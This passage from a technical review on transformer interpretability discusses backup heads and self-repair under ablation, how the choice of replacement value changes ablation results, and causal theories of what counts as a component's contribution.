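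In Gong and colleagues' data, the eight backups' total direct contribution rose by 1.11 after the name movers were removed, but the average drop caused by removing one backup rose only from 0.046 to 0.102, or by about 0.45 summed over the eight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures imply a larger rise in this average, from 0.06 to 0.19. The two studies agree that the backups as a group matter more after the removal, but about four fifths of the rise in the table comes from L10H2 and L11H2.

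The conditional co-ablation score adds to the apparent conflict because it measures effects across the whole vocabulary. For each documented backup head, less than 1 per cent of the measured effect is in the difference between the two names' logits. A head can therefore have a high score even if it has become no more important for choosing "Mary" over "John".

The replacements also differ. Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a prompt with other names. A name mover that has copied the wrong name may still signal that some name has been copied, which could keep L10H10 from responding. However, the averages Wang and colleagues used should preserve that signal too, and they still found the backups. Gong and colleagues' AUC also stayed above 0.96 when they used averages or outputs from random tokens of other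 IOI prompts. The difference between direct and total effects is therefore the more likely explanation. Measuring both effects for L10H10 under each kind of replacement would show which explanation is correct.

### Redundancy and gradient rankings

Redundancy can also reverse the result of a comparison between two ranking methods. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP layers). Ye ranked them once by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, which is often used to decide what to prune, and once by the accuracy lost when each was replaced with its average output.

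The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where one of the ten models had a correlation of −0.18. Ye calls components with large gradients but little effect when ablated "Gradient Bloats", and those with small gradients but a large effect "Hidden Heroes". In the sorting models, the Bloats were mostly in the second layer and the Heroes in the last.

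Ablating a single Bloat head in a sorting model reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating a model's Bloat heads together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye's counts imply three or four Bloat heads per model, so the joint loss was probably about four times the sum of the individual losses. Ye describes it as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss from one head instead of the sum. Redundancy varied greatly between models. In one model the joint loss was 73 points, although single ablations had slightly improved accuracy on average. In another it was 14 points, compared with 9 for a single ablation.

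Ye concludes that gradients overvalue the Bloats, but the joint ablations suggest that single ablations undervalue them. When Ye removed two components at a time from the sorting models, removing two Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points on average and removing two Heroes lowered it by 13.9, although the losses varied widely. The gradient ranking therefore better reflected the importance of these components as a group, while single ablation showed only what the network can lose one at a time. For reversal, removing the Heroes did more damage, lowering performance by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the Bloats. Ye did not test pretrained language models, and the gradient of a head's weights differs from an attribution patching score.

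### The cost of searching over sets

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and more than 10⁴³ sets of any size. Testing every set is impossible even in this small model, so methods such as Shapley values, which average a component's effect over many sets, usually rely on a sample of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that no exact method is practical for the models researchers now care about. They suggest automating the discovery of components with similar functions, so that researchers can test those components as groups instead of testing arbitrary sets.

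Conditional co-ablation keeps the number of runs low by fixing one set of components in advance. For the three name movers and 141 candidates, it takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts, plus one intact run. Testing every candidate with each name mover separately takes 567 ablated runs and reaches an AUC of 0.927, so most of the useful information in this circuit comes from pair interactions.

The saving depends on already knowing which heads to remove first. The set can be incomplete, since removing just one name mover gives an AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads lowers the AUC more than leaving out name movers does. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowers it to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues leave finding the first set as a separate problem.

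## Experiments that vary the strength and the replacement value

When researchers remove an attention head, they replace its output with another value. Later components respond to that value as well as to the loss of the original output. To separate the two responses, researchers can try several replacement values, or move the head's output only part of the way towards one.

### Five kinds of replacement

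Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning for later components, and the head may not output zero on any text. Another crude option is to add random noise to the prompt's token embeddings and use the resulting activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that both methods can take a model far from its usual states.

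Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. Miller and colleagues prefer these methods because they stay closer to normal activations and delete only the information that varies across the set. The choice of prompts therefore determines which information the experiment removes.

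Replacing an activation with its average or with a resampled value can still put the model in an unnatural state. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones. If the two are equally common, its average is 3, a value the neuron may never take. Resampling always supplies an activation that the model has produced, but combines it with the residual stream of a different prompt. For example, a name mover head's resampled output may promote "Alice" as the next word in a prompt that doesn't mention her.

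Optimal ablation, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's average loss lowest. This limits the damage that the replacement itself does, but the component may never output that value. Later components also respond during the search for the constant, so the search favours values that they compensate for well.

### How the choice changes a circuit's score

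The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list in testing a circuit. The others are how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, which tokens to ablate, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, including those on gender bias and IOI, and found that no two made the same choices. They concluded that a circuit's score partly reflects the researchers' method, because the ablation determines the task the circuit must perform.

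For IOI, the faithfulness score is

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference after the ablation) / (logit difference of the intact model)

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit scores 87 per cent with their averages as the replacement values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from prompts with unrelated names, and with the loss they measured, the circuit would score about 60 per cent. The two procedures also ablate different tokens, so the replacement value may not explain the whole gap.

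Two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can also give different results. We can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean outputs. Miller and colleagues point out that in the second test, the clean signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

The ranking of individual heads also depends on the replacement value. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone. The probability that a documented backup head outranked another head was 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with averages, 0.69 with resampled outputs, and 0.70 with random values of matching mean and spread. When heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed, this probability varied much less, from 0.94 to 0.97.

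### The dose of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues compare all these replacements on one scale. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of this margin. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 per cent.

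Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 as the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a as the difference, a replacement value v has the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation. A dose of 0 sets the activation halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

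Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, Δ is −4, and zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 3 / (−4) = −1.5, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is +1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the neuron's signal instead of removing it.

Mean ablation with a value of 3 has a dose of 0 on this pair. On another pair, with activations of 4 and 3.6, the same value has a dose of −4 for the first statement, because calculating the dose involves dividing by the small difference between the activations. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation reached absolute doses as large as 5.1. On IOI, they found that it gave L9H6 a dose outside the range −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of the prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for L9H9.

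When resampling draws from an even mix of true and false statements, the drawn statement has the same truth value as the original about half the time. The dose is then near 1, and the ablation removes almost nothing. Otherwise, the dose is near −1, and the ablation reverses the signal.

The scale is this simple only because the task has two classes and a neuron's activation is a single number. With more classes, the same replacement can have a different strength for each later component that receives it as input.

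### Measuring a later unit at each dose

To see how later parts of the model respond, Ahmad and colleagues combined two interventions. Their later "units" are single neurons, or single directions in which an attention head or MLP layer writes. For each unit and dose, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core set to dose λ, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, calculated from the partner's side, and store the later unit's activation.
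3. Repeat the first run with the later unit set to the stored activation. The fall in the margin is the unit's contribution at dose λ.

This is noising in a model whose core has already been altered. Everything after the unit may respond, so the result is a total indirect effect at that dose, with the prompt as the treatment. A positive contribution means the unit supports the right verdict.

Across doses from −1 to 1, they found that a unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

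contribution(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, where the core has the same activation for both statements. Any contribution at that dose must therefore depend on information from elsewhere. The slope γ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

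One neuron in Qwen's layer 27 changes the margin by −1.79 − 1.16λ logits. It lowers the margin by about 2.95 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 1.79 when the core is neutral (λ = 0). Someone who compared only those two conditions would record 1.16 logits of self-repair, although the neuron lowers the right answer's margin in both, and still lowers it slightly when the core is fully reversed.

Before intervening, the researchers searched the weights to choose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of these units, 81 come after the core and so can respond to it.

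| Model | Units tested | Negative slope | Positive slope | No reliable slope | R² at new doses | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Total | 81 | 52 | 16 | 13 | | |

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, using one slope per unit but separate constants for true and false statements. They then used the lines to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The R² column gives the share of the variation at these new doses that the lines explained. The median error was at most 9 per cent of the range of a unit's contributions. With a single constant for true and false statements, the lines for Mistral were less accurate than simply predicting each unit's average.

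The last column compares the size of each slope with the model's weights. A neuron always writes to the residual stream in the same direction, and later units read from fixed directions. Units whose reading directions were better aligned with the core's writing direction tended to have steeper slopes. The alignment doesn't predict a slope's sign or exact size, and it correlates about as well with the unit's contribution in the intact model as it does with the slope's size. It also can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one, since a unit has to read the core's output to respond in either way.

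### What a straight line rules out

Comparing an intact model with an ablated one gives only two points, which any kind of response could fit. Intermediate doses can reveal a sudden switch, because if a unit stayed idle until the core's signal fell below some level, its contribution would be flat and then rise. The results count against such a switch for most of the units tested. They don't count against a gradual reaction to the loss, because a unit that responded in proportion to how far the core had moved from its normal activation would also give a straight line between doses of 1 and −1.

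Nor do the results show that each unit was already working against the core's answer. The two small networks from the section on total, controlled and natural effects make this clear. In one, a backup supplies B = 0.7·S·(1 − M), and in the other, an eraser supplies E = −0.7·M. The head's activation M is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so at dose λ it is (1 + λ)/2 on the clean prompt and (1 − λ)/2 on the corrupted one. Applying the three steps to the later component gives these contributions:

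| Dose of the head | Backup | Eraser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The backup's contribution is 0.35 − 0.35λ and the eraser's is −0.7λ, where λ is the dose. Both are linear with negative slopes, so both components count as counterweights, even though the backup contributes nothing in the intact model. The slope alone doesn't distinguish backup from erasure, but the contribution at dose 1 does here, because it is 0 for the backup and −0.7 for the eraser.

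Some of the real units differ from the eraser. One direction in a Mistral attention head has a slope of −0.08 and a constant of 0.30, so by the fitted line it adds about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model. Several of Llama's counterweights contribute almost exactly zero in the intact model. The same unit can therefore have a fixed response to the core and be a backup that is idle in normal use.

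The evidence that the response is a straight line is also limited. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Joining the two nearest measured points with a straight line gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues answer that the curvature is small, since allowing for it changes the slopes by less than their standard errors. This is weak support because the doses are symmetric around zero, so adding a squared term hardly changes the slope however curved the response is.

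Past a dose of −1, which is full reversal, the response saturates and the line overestimates it. Only 10 of the 68 units with reliable slopes continued to follow their lines beyond that dose. Zero and mean ablation often produce doses outside the range from −1 to 1, so we can't use the law to predict their effects exactly.

The 68 units counted were those whose slopes differed reliably from zero, whether or not their responses followed a straight line. One Mistral neuron qualified even though its line predicted responses at the new doses no better than its average response did. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

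The units are also a narrow selection from one task. In Qwen, a search of the weights marked 6,310 units as related to truth or falsity, and the fits cover 16. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the compensating units restored only 6 to 11 per cent of the margin that altering the core had removed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a unit that has almost no coupling to the core and activates only after an ablation.

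### Ten heads in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI, using 300 pairs of prompts with the names swapped and the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. They examined ten heads in the next two layers. Seven had a reliable slope and a nearly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative.

L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. This is good evidence that its part in self-repair is a fixed response to what the name movers write. L11H2 and L10H2 had the next steepest slopes, at −0.13 and −0.08. These are the same two backup heads whose importance rose most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers.

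At first, a line fit the response of L11H10, the other negative name mover, poorly (R² = 0.41), because the response fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers also swapped L10H7's output, R² rose to 0.97. L11H10 responds partly to L10H7, so a bend in one head's response can come from another head between it and the core.

The heads that behave most like name movers responded least. The slopes were −0.004 for L10H1, −0.012 for L10H6 and −0.018 for L10H10, and only the last was reliably different from zero. When the researchers used the reference run from the true/false task instead, all ten heads had slopes reliably different from zero, but the lines predicted responses at new doses less accurately.

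The swap itself may explain these small slopes. At a dose of −1, the name movers still copy a name, but the wrong one. If L10H10 responds when no name has been copied, deleting the name movers would trigger that response but swapping the names would not. In addition, the measured quantity is a total effect, so components after L10H10 could hide an increase in its direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that backup in IOI is the release of a coupling that was already active. Their evidence is strong for L10H7 but weak for L10H10.

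The slopes were larger for heads whose query weights were better aligned with the name movers' output, with a rank correlation of 0.82, while key and value weights showed no such relationship. This hints that the coupling works through queries, which determine where a head attends from the final token. It also fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers' output changes how much later heads attend to names.

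### Removing the name movers by degrees

Gong and colleagues deleted the three name mover heads in steps, scaling their output down by a quarter at a time, and measured how much removing one more head lowered the logit difference.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Loss from removing a backup | Loss from removing a random head | Size of the backups' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
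| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 | −0.004 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 | −0.009 | 1.038 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 | −0.014 | 1.077 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 | −0.019 | 1.114 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 | −0.023 | 1.150 |

Each step raised the average effect of a backup by 0.014 or 0.015, with no sign of a threshold. The backups' outputs grew just as steadily. Removing the name movers one at a time instead also gave a steady rise, from 0.046 with none removed to 0.059 with one, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with three.

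These figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, which can make sudden changes look gradual. If one head switched on after a quarter of the signal was gone and another after half, the average could still rise in even steps. The same caution applies to the true/false task, where Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to averages over hundreds of statements. Separate curves for each head and prompt would better test whether the changes are gradual.

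The first row shows that the backups, as a group, were already helping slightly in the intact model, so the end of an earlier opposition to the right name can't explain all of their response. GPT-2 small is better described as a model in which the name movers' output suppresses the backups, and suppresses them less as that output shrinks. The experiment supports a response in proportion to the loss, but it doesn't show whether each head responds this way.

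### Disturbances of the same size

If almost any change of a given size would cause the same drop in performance, the drop says little about what the component was computing. The shuffled controls in Kousar and Zia's study of image classifiers test for this. They define the content effect of a block as

C = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation

A positive C means that losing the block's output does more damage than an equally large disturbance at the same place. The study mainly uses MambaVision models, which mix attention with Mamba blocks, another way of combining information across an image. For single blocks of the smallest model, C averaged only −0.016 percentage points, but the damage from removing a block averaged only 0.34 points. Kousar and Zia therefore also compared the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage. The ratio was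 0.20 for this model, versus 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, which use only attention. A block's computation therefore accounts for some of the damage in MambaVision, but much less than in DeiT-Small.

The position of the disturbance mattered more. Two disturbances of about the same size relative to the residual stream reduced performance by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. A difference between two components' ablation scores may therefore partly reflect how fragile the model is at those two places.

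A shuffled disturbance can be unnatural too, because it may put large numbers where the model normally has small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia added a second control that keeps every number in place but flips the signs of a random half. For MambaVision, both controls led to the same conclusion.

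Resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. The size of the disturbance alone could explain this. If a block's output typically lies a distance σ from its average, mean ablation moves it by about σ. Two independent outputs typically differ by √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.41σ, so resampling moves the output further even if it removes no more information.

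A control for removing several blocks together must match the resulting disturbances in both size and alignment. Removing the blocks may push the residual stream repeatedly in the same direction, while shuffling each block separately produces disturbances that partly cancel. Shuffling every block within a stage of the network in the same way keeps the disturbances aligned. The table shows the accuracy lost in the smallest MambaVision model, in percentage points.

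| Blocks removed | Real ablation | Shuffled separately | Shuffled in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Removing all the attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 6.96 times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The ratio was 2.52 in the aligned control, which used meaningless disturbances of the same size and alignment, so more than a third of the accuracy loss would have occurred with such disturbances. The rest depended on what the blocks compute. This is fairly strong evidence that the blocks can partly compensate for one another's removal.

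The evidence for mutual backup between pairs of blocks is much weaker. Removing both blocks together did more damage than removing them separately for several pairs of attention blocks, which looks like mutual backup. But among the four strongest pairs, only one significantly exceeded the aligned control. An excess loss from removing two components together is therefore not enough to show that either backs up the other. For the IOI backups, Gong and colleagues compared the excess with that of random sets of heads, whose outputs may be smaller and less aligned than those of name movers.

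### When the replacement creates the compensation

A poorly chosen replacement value can make a model appear to self-repair when it doesn't. For example, suppose the neuron whose activation is 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones raises the logit of "True" in proportion to its activation. On a false statement, swapping in the activation of 5 from the paired true statement hurts the right answer, which suggests that the neuron normally supports that answer. Setting the activation to zero helps the right answer. A researcher who expected zeroing to hurt might conclude that later components had more than compensated for the loss, even though none had responded.

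Resampling can mislead in a similar way. If the other prompt gives the component nearly the same activation, the model's output barely changes, and a researcher who expected to remove the component's whole contribution would record complete repair. Another draw might reverse the signal and have twice the expected effect. Such draws could explain some of the variation in self-repair between prompts.

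Rushing and Nanda's formula prevents both mistakes because it compares the loss with the change in the component's direct effect, not with its original contribution. But it doesn't exclude real responses to an unusual replacement. For example, normalisation amplifies the remaining signal when replacing a component's output with zero shortens the residual stream. To check for this, Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact run. With those factors fixed, the documented backups kept about 81 per cent of their increase in effect, and the probability that one outranked another head rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Four kinds of replacement also gave similar rankings. Together, these results make it unlikely that zeros or normalisation created the backups' response.

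Some units in the true/false task passed a comparable test. Ahmad and colleagues disturbed the models with a learned change to every layer, the swap of core activations, and both at once. Of the 31 units they tested in all three ways, 15 came to support the right verdict on both true and false statements each time. The others did so under only some of the interventions, or for only one kind of statement, so a single ablation would have given an incomplete list of the units that can compensate.

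## Arguments over which quantity is the component's contribution

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head was irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if later components fully make up for its loss. They leave the question open. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact model or with the circuits that compensate after an ablation.

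The small backup network illustrates the disagreement. On the clean prompt, the head M supplies the whole output of 1. The backup B supplies nothing while M is working and 0.7 once M is removed. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

| Quantity | Head M | Backup B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: what it adds in the intact run | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total effect: the loss from removing it alone | 0.3 | 0 |
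| Conditional effect: the loss from removing it once the other is gone | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value: the average of the two losses above | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Two researchers could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about which of them is M's contribution.

### What the head did and what its loss would cost

The direct effect describes what happened in this run. B wrote nothing, so M produced the entire answer, and what B would have done in other circumstances seems irrelevant. Pearl calls such questions attributional and quotes a US court in a discrimination case, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

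Direct effects can also be more stable than total ones. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect, unlike its direct effect, therefore depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant. Similarly, if further training destroyed B, M's total effect would rise from 0.3 to 1.0 while its direct effect stayed at 1.0.

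The main difficulty with treating a component's direct effect as its contribution is that later components may erase what it writes. Suppose some other component supplies 1, M writes another 1, and a later eraser writes −1 whenever M writes 1. The output is 1 with or without M, yet M's direct effect is 1.0. McGrath and colleagues therefore argue that we can't interpret a layer's output from its direct effect alone if later layers are bound to undo part of it. Another difficulty is that the S-inhibition heads have almost no direct effect, even though they steer the name movers towards the right name.

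The total effect avoids both problems because it measures what happens when someone removes the component and then uses the model. Pearl recommends it for judging a drug when patients will keep taking aspirin as they do now. An engineer who wants to delete one head is in the same position, and for that decision M's contribution is 0.3. But the total effects of separate components don't necessarily sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing M alone reduces the behaviour by 0.3 and removing B alone doesn't reduce it, but removing both reduces it by 1, so an engineer who deleted both based on their separate scores would destroy the behaviour.

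McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, a ranking by total effect would be least reliable for the components that matter most. Their results support a milder version of this claim, because compensation grew with a layer's direct effect but usually remained smaller than it. That would shrink the differences in total effect between components without reversing their order.

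Now suppose B could supply 1.0 instead of 0.7. M's total effect would be 0, but its direct effect would still be 1.0. M would not matter to a decision about deleting one head, even though it was wholly responsible for the answer the model gave. These claims don't seem to conflict, since the first is about what would happen if M were deleted and the second is about what happened when the model ran intact.

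Pearl's distinction between prescriptive (controlled) and descriptive (natural) effects helps sort such questions. If a planned compression will silence B, the relevant quantity is the prescriptive effect of M with B fixed at 0, which is 1.0. Someone explaining an ordinary run needs the descriptive effect, but descriptive effects can also guide decisions. For example, a firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction, which Pearl points out is a natural direct effect.

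### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the trouble with ablation to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. The counterfactual theory defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it (**overdetermination**). The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so under this theory neither throw caused it to break.

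In **preemption**, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's, which would otherwise have shattered it, can arrive. The test still fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, even though she clearly broke the bottle. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption because the first component's activity likewise keeps the second from having an effect.

Mueller expects an ablation to find the first component and miss only its backup. This is true when the compensation is partial, as it is for M, whose removal still causes a drop of 0.3, but not when the compensation is complete. Noising L9H6 in the IOI circuit even improves the answer, so a search for helpful heads would miss this name mover as well as its backups.

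Overdetermination can occur in a network when two neurons can each drive a later one to its maximum. For example, if the later neuron's output is the smaller of 1 and A₁ + A₂, and both A₁ and A₂ are 1, removing either neuron leaves the output at 1. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, where several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes it. Preemption is therefore better documented, but it is also easier to investigate, because researchers can remove the components they have already found and look for new ones, whereas with overdetermination they may have found no components to start from.

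Mueller argues that missing a few redundant components could bias the overall findings, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Effects in a network vary in degree, but this does little to help, since researchers usually apply a cut-off that divides components into causes and non-causes. Mueller recommends removing a component's high activation where it is active and also injecting that activation where the component is normally inactive. In the example with two neurons, turning on A₁ when both are off raises the output from 0 to 1.

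Mueller also questions whether the final answer is always the right thing to measure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder too. Similarly, a head can strongly affect a later head that matters to the answer without affecting the answer.

For example, an earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, had found a feature in layer 3 (counting from zero) that promotes the next item in a list, such as "4" after "1, 2, 3", but the circuit for the answer showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature's activation instead of on the answer, and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. If we define a component's contribution only by its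 effect on the answer, we miss how the model recognises the list.

### Halpern's test for an actual cause

McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular event, might settle who is responsible after an ablation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that handles preemption well. A set of variables with their actual values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

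1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some way to change the variables so that the outcome no longer occurs, while some set of other variables, possibly empty, stays frozen at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Halpern's modified definition lets us hold facts fixed only at values that actually occurred. In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Earlier versions of the definition also let us suppose that Billy never threw, and needed further restrictions to avoid counting his throw as a cause.

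To apply this to the backup network, we need a yes-or-no outcome. We can say the answer "survives" if Y is above 0.5. In the intact run, M is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1, so the answer survives. If we remove M, Y is 0.7 and the answer still survives, so the but-for test fails. If we remove M while holding B at its actual value of 0, Y falls to 0, so M is a cause of the answer.

The backup is not a cause, because disabling it while M is working makes no difference, whichever other variables we freeze. M and the backup together are not a cause either, because M is enough by itself and the third condition excludes any set with unnecessary members.

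This calculation is the same experiment as removing M with later components frozen at their clean values. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, similarly describe freezing variables as a way to keep other influences from masking or compensating for the change. Halpern's definition only allows freezing a component at its actual value, so freezing at zero or at an average would not fit unless the component had that value. The definition covers more than direct effects. The frozen set can be empty, so a head that works entirely through other heads is also a cause if removing it changes the outcome.

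Freezing doesn't reveal overdetermined causes. If we hold A₂ at its actual value of 1 and remove A₁, the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. Distinguishing the two cases matters in practice because freezing can reveal a head that has an idle backup, but finding two simultaneously sufficient heads requires removing them together.

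The need for a yes-or-no outcome is a drawback. If the threshold were 0.8 instead of 0.5, removing M would be enough to change the outcome. For the IOI prompts at the start, the natural outcome is that "Mary" scores higher than "John". L9H9 directly supplied 2.99 of the average gap of 3.55 logits, so removing it with everything later frozen would leave "Mary" ahead by 0.56 on average. Freezing a different set of components might change the result. If no set did, L9H9 would be at best part of a cause, perhaps together with another name mover, even though it supplied most of the gap.

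Erasure causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example, another component supplies 1, M writes 1 and the eraser writes −1. Holding the eraser at −1 and removing M brings the output to 0, so M counts as a cause of an answer it did nothing to bring about. Halpern mentions that some theorists handle awkward cases by excluding abnormal situations, but that would not obviously help here. It is abnormal for an eraser to write −1 when M is missing, but it is also abnormal for a backup to write nothing when the head it backs up is missing, and whether M counts as a cause in the backup network depends on that second situation.

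The search can also be long. One suitable frozen set is enough to show that L9H9 is a cause, but showing that it is not a cause would require ruling out every set of the 24 heads in the two later layers, about 17 million sets even ignoring the MLP layers. Strobel and colleagues have a faster method for finding which input features cause a network's prediction, and it handles up to 28 variables within three minutes. In their experiments, 68.7 per cent of cases had more than one minimal cause, so even a complete search often fails to identify a single cause.

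Halpern thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful. He knows of no convincing way to prove the definition right, and doesn't claim to have done so.

### Whether an idle backup deserves credit

B's contribution is zero by the direct effect, the total effect and Halpern's definition, but 0.7 by the conditional effect. The best argument for the conditional effect is that it can reveal an idle backup that looks irrelevant in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues scored heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed, the documented IOI backups ranked much higher than when they removed heads one at a time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Removing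 M reveals B's role in a similar way.

The conditional effect matters to anyone who wants to delete a behaviour and be sure it is gone. But it describes what B can do rather than what B did in the run, and it depends on what the experimenter removed first. An experimenter with enough freedom to choose what to remove might make many components look important.

A **Shapley value** avoids choosing one situation by averaging over them. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, defines each one as the average difference a participant makes over all orders in which the participants could join. In the backup network there are two orders. If M joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, it raises the output to 0.7, and M adds the remaining 0.3. The averages are

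M: (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65  and  B: (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35

Shapley values are attractive mainly because they add up to the full output of 1, while total effects in the same network add up to only 0.3. They also apply the same rule to both components, so nobody has to decide in advance which is the primary and which is the backup.

The 0.35 nevertheless comes entirely from a situation that did not occur. Worse, M loses credit because of an idle backup that had no influence on what M did. If we add a second idle backup, which can also supply 0.7 but adds nothing when the first is present, M joins first in only a third of the orders and adds 0.3 in the rest, so its value falls from 0.65 to about 0.53. With more and more idle backups, it would approach 0.3, the total effect.

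Weighting the orders equally is also hard to justify as a description of normal use. If M failed in one run out of a hundred, B would supply an average of 0.007 per run, not 0.35. An idle backup contributes to the model's robustness, but it is misleading to express that contribution as a share of an answer the backup did not help produce.

The averaging also hides differences between networks. M has a Shapley value of 0.65 both in the backup network and in the small erasure network, where a later component removes 70 per cent of what M writes. Only the later component's Shapley value distinguishes the two, at 0.35 for the backup and −0.35 for the eraser.

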